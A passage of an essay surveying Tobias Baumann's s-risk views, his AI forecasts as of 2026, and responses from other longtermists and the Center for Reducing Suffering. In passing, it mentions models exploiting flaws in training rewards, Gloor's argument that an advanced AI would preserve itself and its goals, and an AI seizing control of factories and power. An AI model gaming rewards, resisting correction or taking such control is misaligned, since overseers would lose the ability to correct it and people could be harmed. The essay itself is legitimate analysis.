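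*Summary of my views on AI risk* brings these forecasts together. The current text is undated but probably from 2019 or later, because it cites the alignment essay by the title Baumann gave it on 2 January 2019, when he added "narrow" at Dai's suggestion. He calls the chance of advanced AI within 10 or 20 years very small. He expects AI to overtake people in one area after another, with no single actor able to seize all power. He thinks general intelligence might emerge from many specialised AI services, an idea he takes from the engineer Eric Drexler, or that software copies of human brains might come first.

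If so, shaping AI may not be a particularly good way to influence the far future. Baumann compares AI to electricity, which changed society enormously, though past altruists arguably didn't need to prioritise its development. But electricity has no goals, and nobody could have used it to fix a civilisation's values permanently. Baumann accepts that a single AI might eventually do this, but he expects a long period with many competing actors first.

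### The forecasts in late 2026

Baumann's ten-year window runs until late 2028, so his main forecast is still open. By the definition he favours, on which autonomous machines contribute at least half of the global economy, AGI has clearly not arrived. But later progress has weakened his reasons for confidence. General-purpose models now write software, prove new theorems and handle many tasks nobody specifically trained them for, which goes well beyond the transfer between games he was waiting for. Money did speed up progress, largely by paying for computing power. His estimate of 1–2% looks much too low, although that is easier to see now than in 2018.

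If AGI arrives by 2028, that alone won't refute Baumann, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. But it would be evidence for the 10% forecast, which made AGI five times as likely as his 2% did. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should then be about 83% confident in the higher one. If AGI does not arrive by then, the same person's confidence in Baumann's figure should rise only from 50% to 52%, because that outcome was likely under both forecasts.

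Share prices responded to AI late. In January 2023 Ben West, commenting on the post by Chow and colleagues, estimated that Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI could raise the company's value by about 60%. Halperin pointed out that this treated several years' revenue as if it came in one. Still, Microsoft's shares moved only about 1% when it announced the deal. In October another commenter, Matthew Barnett, reported that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had risen by about 161% in less than a year. He took this as a reason to keep watching chipmakers' shares. It is also a reason to doubt Baumann's argument, since investors who failed to foresee a boom only months away probably knew little in 2018 about the following decade.

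Baumann was more accurate about how the transition would unfold. AI has overtaken people at some tasks long before others, and several companies have comparable systems. But much of the progress has come from general models rather than specialised services, and nobody has copied a human brain into software. No one yet knows whether a sudden jump in capabilities would follow AGI.

The alignment forecast is also unresolved, because it concerns systems more advanced than any in use today. The investment Baumann predicted has come, and developers train chatbots in roughly the way he sketched, with one model learning which answers people prefer and another learning to produce them. The results are good enough for everyday use, but models also learn to exploit flaws in their training rewards, as Gleave warned.

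Baumann does not seem to have revised any of these forecasts in writing. He and Vinding took questions about the Center for Reducing Suffering's priorities in a public call at the end of 2025, available as *Meet CRS Event Recording*.

### From AI to politics

In 2019 Baumann began writing about risk factors, conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe without being s-risks themselves. Conflict is one such factor, and political polarisation tends to make it worse. This approach suits someone who doubts we can predict future technology, because a less hostile world would be safer whether the threat came from AI or from something nobody has thought of.

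The following year he and David Althaus of the Center on Long-Term Risk published an article on malevolent leaders. The Center for Reducing Suffering's open research questions include which political institutions are least likely to produce such leaders, whether choosing officials by lot would help, and whether AI systems could develop malevolent traits themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on malevolent AI in 2026.

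By September 2020, AI was only one of Baumann's interests. In *AMA* (2020), an online Q&A, he also mentioned space governance, electoral reform, political representation for future generations, and when altruists should spend their money. Asked what success would look like, he described a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises. His example was cultivated meat, which would spare animals without asking people to give up meat.

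Baumann continues in this direction in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, his 2021 list of interventions, and in the last part of his book. The book has chapters on moral advocacy, politics and emerging technologies. The Center for Reducing Suffering's research questions cover the same areas and show how much remains unsettled. Advocates might win concern for animals or artificial minds but find that it fades, or they might provoke a permanent backlash. Voting reform and citizens' assemblies might reduce polarisation, but political work may be too difficult or too crowded to be worth the effort. The Center also asks whether to intervene in technology at all, or instead in the values and institutions that determine how people use it.

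Baumann seems to have changed his emphasis more than his views. He had already argued in *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* that if AI will do what people want, it becomes crucial that they want the right things, and he listed moral advocacy, better policy and global coordination as alternatives to technical work. In the 2020 session he still recommended the Center on Long-Term Risk to donors, so he hadn't abandoned AI safety. The clearest sign of a change in his views is his remark that "x-risk vs s-risk" is perhaps a false dichotomy, since there are many other ways to improve the future.

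The broader strategy, however, depends partly on his forecasts. Moral advocacy and political reform can take decades, so if AGI arrives around 2030, much of their effect may come too late to influence how people first use it. Keeping malevolent people out of power becomes more urgent if powerful AI is close. The argument that alignment is not enough does not depend on when AGI arrives.

### The Center's return to AI

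The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann co-founded, has recently paid more attention to AI, but he did not write the new texts. Its *Strategic plan* remains agnostic about how best to influence AI and warns against focusing on one scenario, such as a rapid takeover by a single system. The unsigned *The case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a research field on how laws, institutions and norms could make AI reduce suffering. Researchers would examine existing proposals, most of which have other aims such as national security, and work out how to change them so that they also protect animals and any artificial minds that can suffer.

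Another unsigned essay, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, considers whether to make AI a top priority. In favour, it cites the growing generality of AI models and work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggesting that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially. Against, it argues that a small group of altruists may have little influence over a technology that attracts so much money and attention. It recommends taking AI seriously without letting it dominate everything else, and suggests working on neglected topics such as artificial suffering and worst-case AI safety. This is close to Baumann's position around 2019, but more urgent.

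Space has had less attention. Baumann had written about space governance by 2020, and in an appeal to donors at the end of 2025, the Center for Reducing Suffering named the spread of factory farms or wild animal suffering into space as an s-risk. But its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions neither AI nor space governance in its plans for 2026. David Veldran, a philosophy student who writes for the center, lists space colonisation among his interests.

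Veldran's main contribution so far concerns AI. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (July 2026), Leighton and Veldran argue that aligning powerful AI with society's current values could make our moral blind spots permanent. Baumann gave a similar warning in 2018, but mainly as a reason to improve people's values. Leighton and Veldran want people who discuss AI safety to pay much more attention to suffering.

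## How did other longtermists respond?

Baumann announced his book *Avoiding the Worst* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 26 October 2022 (Baumann 2022, *New book on s-risks*). He wrote the book mainly for longtermist effective altruists, because he felt that s-risk prevention was "somewhat neglected" in the community and nobody had yet published a comprehensive introduction.

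By April 2026, the announcement had 294 points on the EA Forum, compared with 26 for Baumann's typology of s-risks. Of the posts listed on the forum's *S-risk* page, only the essay on malevolent leaders that Baumann wrote with David Althaus scored higher, with 353.

The announcement also drew 27 comments, but almost none discuss the book's thesis. Eleven are about making an audio version. Others ask for an e-book file, propose a reading group in London, or joke that the cover looks like the Scottish flag. Geoffrey Miller recommended a novel about digital hells. Kat Woods thought that incidental s-risks were the most probable kind, that digital minds were the most likely victims, and that the subject deserved more attention. Denise Melchin had wanted to learn about the practical implications for a while but hadn't known where to start.

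No commenter argued against putting s-risks ahead of extinction or defended it at length. Most commented within a few days and had probably not finished the book. The score shows that many people welcomed a book on the subject, but they could do that without changing their own priorities.

In Baumann's 2020 online Q&A, someone asked whether longtermists who prioritise s-risks disagree with other longtermists about values or about facts. Baumann thought both mattered but guessed that values mattered more. He thought that someone with his own factual beliefs and the values of Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, would probably not make s-risks a top priority, though s-risks would still deserve some concern. Someone else in the discussion mentioned Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who thought s-risks were harder to make progress on than alignment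 but had some enthusiasm for the work.

### Rozas's review

Rozas reviewed Baumann's book in the philosophy journal *Eidos* in 2023. He calls it groundbreaking and mostly agrees with Baumann. He is more confident than Baumann about persuading people to care about all sentient beings. Baumann worries that this could backfire by causing conflict or spreading the wrong values, while Rozas thinks such outcomes are much less plausible than good ones. His main criticisms are three qualifications, two of them about the definition of s-risks.

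The book counts a future as an s-risk only if its total suffering would be both astronomical and unprecedented. Rozas finds this too restrictive. It excludes factory farming, and it is hard to say exactly how much worse factory farming would have to be to qualify. He would count any future that may cause substantial suffering.

Baumann had conceded part of this in 2020. He said that s-risks vary in severity by many orders of magnitude and that the definition tends to hide this. He suggested that "preventing worst-case outcomes" might be a clearer phrase. But his argument for prioritizing s-risks works only if the threshold for counting as one is high. If a second industry the size of factory farming counted as an s-risk, preventing it would not automatically outweigh everything else.

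Rozas also objects to adding up suffering regardless of how mild it is. He imagines an enormous population spread across the universe, whose lives are wonderful except for a few minutes of slight discomfort. As an invented example, suppose 10^25 beings each have five minutes of discomfort, and a minute of discomfort is a millionth as bad as a minute of agony. The total is as bad as 5 × 10^19 minutes of agony, about thirty times as much as if 100 billion people had each spent 30 years in agony. This nearly ideal future would therefore count as a very serious s-risk.

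One option is to look at average wellbeing, but a billion tortured people would barely lower the average in a population of 10^25. Another is to count only lives that contain more bad than good. Rozas admits that every option has unwelcome implications.

Baumann could reply that only severe suffering should count, as he wrote in his 2020 essay on priorities. He also said in the Q&A that one can hold that no amount of happiness outweighs certain extreme forms of suffering without holding this about all suffering. For example, one might accept a minute of drowning in lava for enough happiness, but not a day of it. This deals with Rozas's near-paradise, though Baumann would still have to say where severe suffering begins.

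The third qualification concerns fanaticism, the problem that Pascal's mugging illustrates. Rozas says Baumann accepts that even the tiniest chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome should take priority over everything else. Baumann's estimate that the chance is at least one in a thousand partly answers this, and he was also less committed to the view than Rozas suggests. In 2020 he said he had compared focusing on worst cases with focusing on typical futures, or on futures worse than 90% of the others, and had reached no clear conclusion.

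This does not solve the theoretical problem, since neither Baumann nor Rozas gives a rule for when a probability is too small to act on. Rozas suggests that people who reject fanaticism can work on less severe but more likely s-risks, which is a sensible compromise and close to Baumann's own moderate position.

Baumann's organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, invited people to its introductory fellowship in *Facing Up to the Worst* (2025). The invitation says participants may legitimately decide that s-risks are too unlikely or too intractable to be a top priority. It asks only that they first consider the different ways an s-risk could come about and what might prevent them.

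### Is it different from ordinary AI safety work?

A longtermist could share all of Baumann's values and still doubt that s-risks need their own specialists. If ordinary AI safety research already prevents the worst outcomes, working on it may be the best way to reduce s-risks.

But some of that research might make s-risks more likely. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, Michael St. Jules (2021) pointed out that work which reduces s-risks often reduces extinction risk too. An AI that killed everyone might have no interest in or use for consciousness, so the future might contain little suffering. Preventing extinction would keep open other futures, including some with astronomical suffering. DiGiovanni likewise concludes that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI.

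Lukas Gloor, who had written about s-risks for years, agreed in a February 2023 EA Forum essay that reducing s-risks differs from alignment work, but thought alignment researchers might be better placed to do both. He argued that the most promising ways to reduce s-risks involve the design and training of very powerful AI systems. People had come to s-risks because of their values, and most had not specialised in those technical questions. Alignment researchers had the skills, and those who also liked to think about the long-term future could look for opportunities to reduce s-risks. He recognised that many of them might lack the motivation or have more valuable things to do.

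Gloor did not think ordinary alignment research was enough to address s-risks. Progress in alignment might produce AI systems that get human values slightly wrong, instead of systems whose goals have nothing to do with those values. Systems that are slightly wrong might cause more suffering, because their goals would involve minds and they might create many minds. But someone who expects alignment to fail could still try to make the failure less horrible. Since alignment research could increase or reduce s-risks, he expected its overall effect on them to be smaller than that of work aimed directly at them.

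This argument is persuasive about who should do the technical work, but much of Baumann's agenda is not technical. An alignment researcher has no special advantage in reforming elections or persuading people to care about animals. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also thinks only some of the AI work it recommends, such as research on how AI systems interact with one another, is directly relevant to s-risks.

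The division has become less clear at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which now has two lines of research. One is conceptual work on safe Pareto improvements, which grew out of the idea of surrogate goals. The other is experimental work on model personas, the characters that AI models take on, and much of it would fit easily into an ordinary AI safety programme.

### Gloor and Vinding on whether AI should come first

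People who share Baumann's concern for suffering have also disagreed about whether to focus on AI at all. Gloor argued that they should in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016, revised until 2019). He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so the most intelligent agents are the most likely to shape the future. He thought there was a decent chance that machines would surpass humans this century, at least 15% even on highly conservative assumptions. The final steps might be quick, because AI systems could help improve AI. An advanced AI would try to preserve itself and its goals, so whoever influenced those goals at the start could have a lasting effect. Gloor thought this made AI paramount both for people who want to prevent suffering and for those who hope for a wonderful future.

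Vinding replied to the essay paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018). His main complaint was that "intelligence" can mean either cognitive ability or the ability to achieve goals in general, and that people shift from one meaning to the other. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Most machines already reach 15–40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only a couple of times. Computing power had grown exponentially for decades while economic growth had stayed fairly stable or slowed a little. Vinding therefore doubted that better software alone would lead to runaway growth.

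He found a similar unsupported inference in Gloor's conclusion. Information technology may well dominate the future, he argued, but it doesn't follow that the goals of a few AI systems will determine everything. He was not confident that anyone had found the best way to reduce suffering, and wanted more research on priorities before people committed to working on AI.

Vinding also doubted that the trial-and-error training behind DeepMind's game-playing programs could bring machines much closer to matching all human abilities. That doubt looks much less reasonable now. His point about physical limits has held up better, because an AI that can prove theorems still needs factories and electricity. But Gloor's argument doesn't require explosive growth. An AI that gained control of existing factories and power stations, even without making them more efficient, could impose its goals for a very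 long time. The more important disagreement is whether any AI could gain such control, which Vinding found extremely hard to imagine.

### People and money

The Center for Reducing Suffering is still very small. In November 2025 it reported seven staff, including four who had recently joined (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). Its yearly budget had been about $125,000, and it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. A confused reader remarked that some organisations would spend as much on one person. A founder explained that many of the staff worked part-time, equivalent in total to about five full-time employees, that pay was moderate, and that he did not need a regular salary.

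A year later, the Center for Reducing Suffering reports having about three full-time equivalents and is trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. In its previous appeal, it estimated that $200,000 would support three full-time staff, or about $67,000 each. At that rate, $100,000 would pay one researcher for 18 months. All its money comes from individual donors, although it has been looking for other sources. In 2020, Baumann said that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, was not focused on s-risks, and that work on them was therefore probably shorter of money than other longtermist work.

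Other organisations working on similar questions are asking for larger sums. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sought $400,000 for 2026, mostly to hire AI researchers and pay for experiments. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) had a target of $3.9 million. Forethought studies the transition to superintelligent AI, including the danger that someone uses AI to seize power. These figures are targets, not amounts received.

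There are also far fewer people working on s-risks than on AI safety. In its s-risk profile, first published in 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on s-risks. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000. The ratio is at least 20 to 1, though the estimates come from different years and some alignment research may reduce s-risks too. 80,000 Hours also estimates that under 10,000 people work on reducing risks from AI of any kind. Even Baumann's opponents could agree that s-risks are neglected, but they might think the number of people working on them is about right.

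### Where s-risks rank now

In 2022, 80,000 Hours classed s-risks as a potential highest priority, meaning that further investigation might place them among the top global problems. Its profile recommends work on them only "sometimes", partly because it guesses that s-risks, by which it here means outcomes so bad that extinction would be better, are much less likely than human extinction. It also says the future may well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far, especially if the population is much larger. Some of those futures would already be s-risks under the definition in Baumann's first FAQ, so part of the apparent disagreement about probability comes from different definitions.

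80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) places s-risks among the "emerging priorities", which are more speculative but could become critical as AI develops. 80,000 Hours still listed them there in late 2026, alongside digital minds and space governance. Its list of core problems begins with loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics.

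Several of these newer topics overlap with Baumann's, and his influence on some of them is clear. The s-risk profile uses the Center's division into agential, incidental and natural s-risks, and its reading list includes three of his works. 80,000 Hours also added space governance to an earlier list of problems after Baumann suggested it in a comment.

80,000 Hours, though, attributes most of the recent interest to progress in AI, which has brought more problems into view. Forethought also starts from the arrival of superintelligent AI, and wants to work on space governance and digital rights. People who expect that transition soon will naturally ask who will control space and whether AI systems can be harmed, even if they have never read about s-risks. 80,000 Hours files two interviews with MacAskill, from 2025 and 2026, under s-risks, but this shows only that the subjects overlap. Longtermists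 can work on all these questions without accepting that preventing astronomical suffering matters more than preventing extinction.
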